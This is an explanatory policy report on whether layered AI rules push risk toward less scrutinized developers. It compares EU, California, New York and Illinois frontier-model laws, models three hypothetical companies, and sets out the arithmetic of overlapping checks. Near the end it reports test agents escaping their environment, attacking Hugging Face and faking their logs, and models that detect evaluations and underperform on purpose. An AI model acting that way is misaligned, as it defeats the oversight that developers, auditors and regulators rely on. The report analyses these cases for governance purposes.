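# Does cumulative regulatory burden push AI risk toward less scrutinized actors?

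## The argument that rules push AI risk elsewhere, and its premises

AI regulation consists of the laws and official requirements that govern how companies build, test, release and use AI systems. Most of it is new. The European Union has its AI Act, and several US states have passed their own laws. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent audits.

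Some critics of AI regulation argue that each obligation may be reasonable, but that together they cost so much that smaller developers quit and some of the work moves to people and places that regulators watch less. Adding rules could then increase the danger. Defenders reply that several imperfect checks catch more than one does, and that any such shift is small or has other causes.

Concern about the cumulative burden of regulation predates the debate over AI. The US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules, has warned that requirements "even if individually justified" may have undue cumulative effects (quoted in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considering the Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, 2015). In *Cumulative Effects of Regulations*, a 2012 White House memorandum to federal agencies, Sunstein wrote that such burdens "can create special challenges for small businesses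 and startups". Critics of AI regulation add the claim that these burdens move risk to other firms or countries, which neither text discusses.

### Terms

- Regulatory burden is what complying with rules costs a firm in money, staff time and delay. A developer that holds back a model for two months while an auditor finishes testing it bears a burden even if the audit is cheap.
- Regulatory accumulation is the growth of the stock of rules in force as governments add new ones and remove few. QuantGov's *Regulatory Accumulation* notes that new restrictions often compound on old ones and sometimes contradict them. An AI developer sees accumulation when it must report an incident to one state and then, under a newer law, to another state as well.
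- Scrutiny is how much outsiders with power to act can see of a developer's models and safety practices. A state official who receives a lab's incident reports has some view of that lab, and no view of a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home.
- A threshold is a value above which an obligation applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
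- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, is an example.
- Displacement is movement of AI development or use from more to less scrutinized actors because of rules. A hospital that drops a regulated lab's model for a downloaded one to avoid paperwork is a case of it; a hospital that switches because the download is cheaper is not.
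- The displaced share, d, is the share of activity that rules cause to leave scrutinized actors. If scrutinized labs would have run 100 training projects and new rules lead them to drop 10, d is 0.10.
- The replacement rate, m, is the share of the departed activity that reappears with less scrutinized actors. If 4 of those 10 projects start up again at labs that no regulator inspects, m is 0.4. Climate economists call the same quantity the leakage rate.

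In this invented example, d × m is 0.04, so four of the hundred projects come under less scrutiny and six disappear. Whether total risk rises depends on how much more dangerous those four become and how much safer the rules make the ninety that stayed.

### The four premises

The critics' argument runs in four steps:

1. Obligations accumulate, and their joint cost is large.
2. That cost falls hardest on small and new firms.
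3. Some activity therefore moves to less scrutinized actors.
4. That activity is risky enough to cancel the safety that the rules gained.

The claim that regulatory costs accumulate has a weak version, in which the costs of separate rules add up, and a strong version, in which their joint cost exceeds the sum. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) reports that the White House Council of Economic Advisers took the strong view that "the regulatory whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The article also relays three mechanisms from a 2013 paper by Michael Mandel and Diana Carew: accumulated rules can block growth and innovation, conflicting or overlapping rules can have unexpected results, and managers can shift time and money from innovation to compliance.

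*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's cost, and reasons that developers who sell worldwide will pay more because several jurisdictions' rules apply to them. The 17% is the top of a range estimated in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. Complying with several laws could also cost less than the sum of complying with each separately. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four measures that recur in US state bills and foreign rules for developers of the most capable models. One is a written safety framework, and a lab that has written one can probably reuse much of it for the next law.

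The claim about small firms rests on fixed costs. *Computational Compliance* also cites an estimate that the EU Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. That is 20% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns €2 million, and 0.002% for one that earns €20 billion. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), applies the point to US state laws, which it describes as a patchwork of 50 regimes that makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". At a June 2026 roundtable sponsored by an industry group, the American Innovators Network, one chief executive called it "nearly impossible" to comply with every privacy law that applies to an organization (Axios, 2026).

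This argument assumes that the rules apply to small firms. Lawfare (2025) points out that the drafters of two much-disputed state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, limited them to companies spending over $100 million on training runs. Very few start-ups spend that much. The assumption looks stronger for rules without such thresholds, such as privacy law.

Writers on AI often call the movement in the third premise regulatory flight. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a catalogue of reasons why organizations abandon AI systems, uses the phrase for organizations that choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises this danger for the United Kingdom, whose market may be too small to make compliance worthwhile for foreign firms. But a company can stay out of a region without moving development somewhere with less scrutiny.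 It may drop the project altogether, or build it at home as planned and decline to sell it in Britain. In both cases British users lose a product but no development has moved, so d and m need separate estimates.

Activity can also shift without any firm relocating. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from a US technology-policy think tank, argues that compliance diverts engineers and capital at leading Western firms while China's state-backed firms "operate under no comparable burden at home". On that account, the Chinese firms grow faster. Displacement also doesn't require small firms to be the ones harmed. A large lab could decide to train its next model abroad, so the third premise could hold even if the second fails.

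Much of the writing against AI regulation does not address the fourth premise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, bases its case against state AI laws on opportunity cost, meaning the products that nobody develops because regulation stifled them. This argument about lost innovation could be correct even if total risk falls. The argument that rules push risk elsewhere depends on the displaced work being dangerous where it moves.

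Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a moratorium on AI research would shift work to less careful actors. Illegal labs would presumably care less about safety than legal ones, and the least safety-conscious researchers would be the first to join labs in countries without the restriction. But a moratorium would give labs and researchers a much stronger reason to move than a duty to file reports would, and the essay offers predictions without measurements. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, extends the idea to ordinary risk-based rules, under which risk can migrate "from visible to opaque actors". That paper is also conceptual and doesn't estimate how much risk migrates.

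### Concentration and loss of scrutiny

Critics often treat two different outcomes as one. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala's 2026 article for United Nations University, contains both within a few paragraphs: developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to laxer jurisdictions, and complicated rules can entrench big firms that can afford compliance staff everywhere. Both could well happen, but they can change risk in opposite directions.

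If a start-up stops building its own model because compliance costs too much, and its customers move to a large lab, development becomes more concentrated, meaning that fewer firms hold more of the market, but the work usually gets more scrutiny. Large labs are usually the most scrutinized actors in the field. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the number of US firms that produce the most advanced systems at five to ten, few enough for a regulator to know each of them. The start-up, which was below every threshold, may have shown outsiders almost nothing.

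If the customers instead download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, or the start-up reopens in a country with no AI law, scrutiny goes down, but concentration may not rise.

| What happens | Concentration | Scrutiny of the work |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up closes and its customers buy from a large lab | Rises | Usually rises |
| A developer moves to a country with lighter rules | Little change | Falls |
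| A developer keeps its next model just under a threshold | Little change | Falls |
| Customers switch to an open-weight model that they run themselves | May fall | Falls |
| Nobody does the work | May rise | None needed |

More scrutiny does not guarantee less risk. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft and Meta also signed, warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". A flaw in a widely used model can do more damage than the same flaw in an obscure one, even if the widely used model is inspected more closely. Work that escapes scrutiny may also have been harmless. Critics of the rules cannot count the same project twice, both as absorbed by a dominant lab and as lost to an unregulated country.

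### The less scrutinized actors and activities

- Small developers. They train their own models, but below the compute, spending or revenue levels at which the main duties begin.
- Downstream developers, who adapt another company's general-purpose model for a particular use. Under the European Commission's guidelines only a significant modification gives the adapter a model provider's duties. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises a harder case, a person who independently adapts a model whose original training probably broke EU privacy law.
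- Foreign developers. A regulator at home has little view of them, although their own government may have a good one.
- Users of open weights. The Nvidia letter, which argues for open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that safety proposals too often assume one company that controls distribution and can govern what happens downstream.
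- Unreleased models inside large labs. Here the work stays with a heavily scrutinized company and moves out of sight within it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new AI rules in general, yet counts among the more practical proposals a requirement that labs evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors.

Critics fear that regulation will harm small developers. But small developers are also among the actors regulators see least, so driving them out could raise average scrutiny.

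### Who argues for the thesis and who against

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closest to stating the whole argument. It holds that restricting access to AI models, where governments offer no supervised alternative, "may displace risks rather than reduce them". People turn to unapproved tools or to providers outside Western rules, which moves activity that outsiders could partly audit to places with minimal oversight. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of AI chips past US export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Both cases show people getting around a ban. A requirement to publish a safety plan bans nothing, so the incentive to evade it should be weaker, though these cases don't show how much weaker. Gomes still favors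 oversight, and recommends monitored access and safeguards built into the chips.

Companies and investors make this argument more bluntly. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage", or seeking a location or structure subject to lighter rules, would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), says that many state bills burden small developers with no ties to the state, without meaningfully improving safety. Both firms are interested parties, which is a reason to check their claims but not to reject them.

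*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports OpenAI's warning and argues against it. The article draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who grants that digital rules can impose real costs on smaller firms but attributes Europe's lag in technology far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. China also regulates AI, contrary to industry testimony that portrays it as an unregulated refuge. It has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and its regulators held up Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months during a mandatory security assessment. Abiri mainly argues against the broader idea that a country should drop safety rules to win a race, so parts of the article are only loosely related to displacement.

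Other defenders dispute the earlier premises. In *Obama Administration's Latest Sop to the Anti-Regulatory Crowd*, Steinzor and Goodwin (2012) replied to the Sunstein memorandum that an industry faces many rules because it causes many kinds of harm. A coal plant pollutes air and water and leaves toxic ash, and each problem generally needs its own rule. If the total makes a plant unprofitable, they argue, an honest economist should accept that. This is a reason not to count costs alone, but it assumes that the harm stops when the plant closes, whereas the displacement argument claims that the harm moves elsewhere. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, disputes the size of the burden, calling the cost of the most contested state laws "a rounding error" for the few rich companies that they cover.

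Some writers agree that accumulated rules are a problem but still want regulation. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* puts much of the blame on unpredictability, which can lead firms to delay investment even when the immediate burden is light. If so, settled rules might drive away fewer small developers than a long fight over whether to have any. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare accumulated policy patches to hasty code that slows a software team, and ask Congress for one expert agency with broad powers over testing, competition and data.

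## The obligations a frontier AI developer faces in late 2026

In early December 2026, the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 are the two sets of binding rules in force for developers of the most capable AI models. New York's RAISE Act and parts of an Illinois law begin on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's outside audits begin a year later. Congress has passed no comparable statute, and the federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements.

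### In force: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers for breaking them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

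A provider whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train has further duties, regardless of the provider's revenue. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

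Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the Code, a first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. CSIS compared nine state, European and industry frameworks and concludes that no US state law yet covers as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU rules. For example, the EU's list of risks includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws leave out.

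The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, does little to reduce frontier developers' obligations. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and EU lawmakers negotiated it in 2026. As proposed, it postpones the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It would also put the Commission's AI Office, instead of national authorities, in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The proposal keeps the 10^25 presumption and the testing and reporting duties that follow from it.

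Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), creates two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up controlled by a big company can therefore belong to the upper tier.

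Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

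Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, from testing for dangerous capabilities to securing unreleased weights. Their transparency reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They must have an internal channel for anonymous warnings from employees.

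The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts once a catastrophic risk has come about, meaning that a single incident has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most developers will probably file few incident reports, so the framework and the regular summaries are likely to take more work.

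### Enacted but not yet applied: New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the whole text with one close to California's. They dropped the old test, which was based on spending on training runs, and adopted California's two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

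The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still differs from California's in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, that names its owners and contact persons. Large developers also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, can write further rules and may consider new reporting requirements.

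Illinois's law, SB 315, follows the same template and adds an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require annual outside audits of these developers. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, staggers the start:

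- From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers need a disclosure statement like New York's, renewed every year, and must pay a fee.
- From January 1, 2028, they must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. A company that crosses the revenue line later gets 90 days before the audit duty begins.
- The transparency report and the 72-hour incident report carry no start date of their own, so Illinois's default date for new laws governs them, normally January 1 after enactment.

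The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie payment to the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit tests compliance with the Illinois requirements, including whether the developer follows its own framework. It does not directly test whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

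### Voluntary: SB 813 and the White House Accord

California's second law, SB 813, which Newsom approved on September 9, 2026, creates approved auditors called independent verification organizations (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for approval. Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors. If someone later sues over harm, an audit that meets the standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed a companion bill the same day, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry for AI auditors. Together the laws could increase the supply of competent auditors, which developers will need once the Illinois audits begin.

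At the federal level, a June 2, 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to their models before release. Three months later the framework for this process was still secret, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking President Trump to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports discontent among smaller labs about the secrecy. A small company that cannot read the framework will struggle to prepare for a review, though it can legally decline to take part.

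The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

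| Rules and status | Who they cover | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary; above 10^25 also testing, risk reduction and security | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
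| California SB 53, in force | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Transparency report; large developers also framework and internal-use summaries | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same two tiers | As California, plus disclosure statement and fees for large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
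| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 2027 to 2028 | Same two tiers | As New York, plus annual outside audit of large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| California SB 813, voluntary for developers | Auditors who seek state approval | Approved auditors report yearly on their methods and independence | None | Loss of approval |
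| White House Accord, voluntary | The six signatories | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | None known | None in law |

### Three developers

Suppose three US companies each train a general-purpose model from scratch and offer it in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. None has signed the Accord.

- Company A has revenue of $2 billion and trained its model with 3×10^26 FLOP. It is a large frontier developer in all three states. It already owes California a safety framework, full transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports and a channel for whistleblowers. In 2027 it must meet New York's version of most of these and file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. In 2028 it must publish a framework under Illinois law and pay for its first annual audit. In the EU it has every duty for models with systemic risk.
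- Company B has revenue of $80 million and trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. California requires the short transparency report, incident reports, truthful statements about catastrophic risk and protection for whistleblowers. New York and Illinois will require nearly the same, although New York's act has no whistleblower section. None of the states requires Company B to have a safety framework, undergo an audit, file a disclosure statement or pay a fee. In the EU it has the same systemic-risk duties as Company A.
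- Company C has revenue of $80 million and trained with 3×10^25 FLOP. It falls under none of the three state frontier laws, and would have to use more than three times as much compute to do so. In the EU its model is three times over the line, so it has the systemic-risk duties too, unless it persuades the Commission that its model does not pose such risks.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so one lapse by Company A in 2028 could bring three first-violation fines. These would total at most $3 million, or 0.15% of its yearly revenue. The EU can fine Company A up to 3% of its yearly revenue, or $60 million.

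Company B faces no civil fines for breaching its state duties, because the penalty clauses in the three statutes apply only to large frontier developers. Employees who suffer retaliation in California can still sue. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. Since 3% of Company B's revenue is $2.4 million, its maximum is €15 million, about a fifth of its annual revenue. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate and may never come close to that figure, but a cautious start-up would still take it into account.

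Adding New York's and Illinois's laws to California's therefore creates much more work for Company A, somewhat more for Company B and none for Company C. The EU Act's low compute threshold supports the worry about small developers more than the much-criticized patchwork of state frontier laws does. But other state laws do apply to small firms. California already requires developers, including Companies B and C, to post documentation about their training data if they offer generative AI to the public there.

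The thresholds could also come down. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". From 2027, a California agency must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates.

### Repeated, additive and conflicting duties

Much of Company A's list consists of repeated duties, where several authorities require substantially the same work. The safety framework is the main example. The California, New York and Illinois statutes list the same ten topics in almost the same words. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy all three. The EU's wider list of risks requires extra chapters, but a company could use the same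 chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in every version.

Other repeated duties are the quarterly internal-use summaries, which by 2028 go to an office in each state, and the disclosure statements, which are due every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Incident reports are also repeated. If thieves stole Company A's weights and someone died as a result, the company would have to report to New York's financial regulator and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, and to California within 15 days. It would also have to report to the EU's AI Office. The facts would be the same each time, and if the company met the 72-hour deadline, it could send California the same report early.

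Overlapping state requirements produce little new information, but they allow more than one state to enforce them. If a developer broke a promise in its framework and California's attorney general chose not to act, New York's still could.

Additive duties require work that no earlier rule did. The Illinois audit is the clearest case among the state laws. According to CSIS, the first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and SB 53 gained a similar duty in July 2025. Both legislatures removed the duty before the final text, New York's after fierce opposition. A Michigan bill, still far from passage, would also require outside evaluation. The EU's testing duty is additive too, because the EU Act requires developers to run evaluations, while the state laws mostly require them to describe and follow their own approach. Smaller additions include the copyright policy in the EU, the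 whistleblower channels in California and Illinois, and the fees in New York and Illinois.

A duty that is additive now can be duplicated by a later one. The Accord's signatories have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require an audit in 2028. One firm might do both jobs if it meets Illinois's independence rules and covers everything the statute lists.

Duties conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking another. Different deadlines do not conflict, since meeting the shortest one satisfies them all. Most confidentiality rules do not conflict with the duty to publish either, because all three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, or to comply with federal law.

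Two real conflicts are possible, both involving the federal government. The first is that a federal contract might forbid a developer to reveal an incident that state law requires it to report. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with such a contract, but the New York and Illinois statutes have no matching clause. The second involves export controls. According to CSIS, the federal government issued a directive on June 12, 2026, that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The EU Act allows the Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate it. A developer subject to both such a directive and a Commission demand would have to defy one of them, unless the directive exempted foreign officials. These cases are serious but rare, and lighter state laws would not prevent the second.

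### Alignment, deference and preemption

New York's 2026 amendments show how a new law can add fewer duties than its length suggests. Illinois then followed the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state-level model, whereas Levi and colleagues describe the same statute as an addition to a patchwork. Each description fits part of the law, because the definitions, thresholds and frameworks match across states but the audits, fees and some deadlines differ. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three states may set a national standard, because many frontier companies will probably follow the strictest common rule everywhere. In that case, each further state that copies the template adds relatively little to developers' regulatory burden, and less than a state that writes its own rules.

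Each of the three statutes declares its duties cumulative with those under other laws, so obligations add up by default. Clauses that defer to federal rules are the main exception, and they differ in scope:

- California may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rule, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict.
- New York may do the same, but the developer must send the state a copy of every report.
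- Illinois's clause can cover the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent outside audits.

So far these clauses have little to apply to, because the federal framework is voluntary. In California and New York, though, a federal guidance document can qualify as well as a law. If the federal government published suitable voluntary guidance on incident reporting and a developer chose to follow it, breaking that guidance would violate state law. Illinois's clause is harder to satisfy, since the federal document must *require* audits. None of the three clauses defers to the EU. Another Illinois bill, as introduced, would have treated a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

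SB 813 is milder and directs its agency to accept existing audits and reports where practicable. California and Illinois have also stopped their cities from adding rules on frontier models.

Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, would reduce a developer's obligations fastest. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, an executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. An executive order alone cannot override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a federal rule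 based on one, or a court ruling. Congress had passed no such act by early December 2026. By its own terms, SB 53 ceases to apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

The effect of preemption would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal statute could require one framework, one incident report and one annual audit, and forbid states to require their own. Company A would then avoid nearly all the domestic duplication but still face the audit. Preemption without equivalent federal duties would remove the additive rules as well as the duplicates. It would end the Illinois audit, the state protections for safety staff who report dangers, and the quarterly summaries from which officials learn how labs use unreleased models.

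If the three laws ended, developers would probably keep publishing safety frameworks, as the big ones did before any state required it, but no state could fine them for breaking their own promises. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, treats the power to impose such fines as a strength of the state laws, since it holds developers to their safety commitments without prescriptive rules that would soon be outdated. Company B would lose the only frontier-specific duties it has in the United States, while nothing would change for Company C.

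## Why several layers of rules might make AI safer

Replacing the three state laws with one federal statute would save a large developer a lot of repeated work, but it would also leave fewer separate chances to catch a mistake. Defenders of layered rules care about those chances because every check misses some failures. If several checks miss different failures, together they catch more than the best of them would alone.

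The political scientist Martin Landau brought this idea from engineering to government in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He criticized administrative reformers for treating any duplication between agencies as waste. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares, and the chance of total failure falls exponentially as the number of spares grows. Landau saw the same principle in the US Constitution, where two chambers of Congress, separate branches and two levels of government overlap. His argument holds only if the parts fail independently, since a second brake line does not help if the same leak empties both.

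The best-known image of layered defenses comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. He compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work, such as a nurse who misreads a label. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers or managers created earlier and that may cause no trouble for years. Understaffing, for example, can open holes in several slices at once, because tired people make more errors and are less likely to notice them.

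### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of failures. If the checks are independent, a failure that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, of failures.

Now suppose that one failure in ten defeats all three checks through a single event or blind spot, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The checks perform as before on the other nine-tenths, so they miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, of all failures. That is about thirteen times the earlier share. In general, the share missed is c + (1 − c)pⁿ, where c is the share of failures that defeats every check, p is each check's miss rate on the rest and n is the number of checks.

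| Number of checks | Missed if the checks are independent | Missed if one failure in ten defeats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

With the shared blind spot, the combined miss rate hardly improves after the third check and can never fall below 10%. Halving the blind spot to 5% would bring the rate for three checks down to 5.8%, which is lower than adding any number of checks could achieve. Two independent checks miss less than any number of checks that share the 10% blind spot, so independence matters more than the number of layers.

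Adding the blind spot also raises each check's own miss rate from 20% to 28%, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. But the conclusion holds even if each check still misses 20% overall, because the three together would then miss 10.1%. The percentages are invented, and real miss rates for AI rules could be much higher or lower.

Layers also produce false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless projects, three independent checks will flag about 14% of them at least once. Developers then have to answer questions about safe work, which adds to their regulatory burden. The formula also holds only if somebody acts on what a check finds. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts post-2008 banking rules to AI labs, treats the gap between finding a risk and acting on it as a separate problem. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that sends each report to a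 group that already has a plan.

### What each check on a developer can detect

| Check | What it can detect | Whose information it uses | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | A weak plan, or conduct that contradicts the plan | The developer's | Dangers that the developer did not foresee; conduct that outsiders cannot see |
| Incident report | Serious events that the developer has noticed | The developer's | Unnoticed events; events outside the legal definition |
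| Whistleblower channel | Problems that managers hide or ignore | Employees' | Problems that no employee knows about |
| Outside audit | Broken promises, missing records, weak controls | Mostly the developer's, plus any tests the auditor runs | A bad plan that the developer follows faithfully; false records |

The four checks miss different things. If a developer plays down an incident in its report to the state, one of its engineers may still know how serious it was. An auditor can notice that the developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, even if no incident followed.

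The whistleblower channel is the only one of the four that can bypass management completely. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed eligibility for its protections. An engineer outside the safety team who happens to find a problem may therefore have less protection than the safety staff.

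All four checks also depend heavily on what the company's own systems record. If the monitoring software misses an event, managers have nothing to report, employees have nothing to disclose and the auditor finds no record of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. An auditor who relied only on those logs would have repeated the false entries.

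Testing has a similar weakness. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognize some evaluations and deliberately underperform on them. A model that hides a dangerous ability from its developer's tests could also hide it from an auditor's, particularly if the tests are similar. Several companies can also share the same failure. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that works on one lab's system and then on similar systems elsewhere before any lab has finished its own review.

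More independent information would help more than another form. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model and weighting them by the experts' independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's weights counts as 1.0 and an hour through the ordinary public interface as 0.2, so 100 hours of fully independent testing through the public interface would count as only 20. These values are placeholders, but the distinction is right, because a regulator who added up raw hours would overstate how well anyone had tested the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a request for still more access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyze their training data.

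Another state that copies California's law adds a second enforcer, but both enforcers rely on the same documents from the developer, so the second law does not help if those documents are wrong.

### When extra safeguards make things worse

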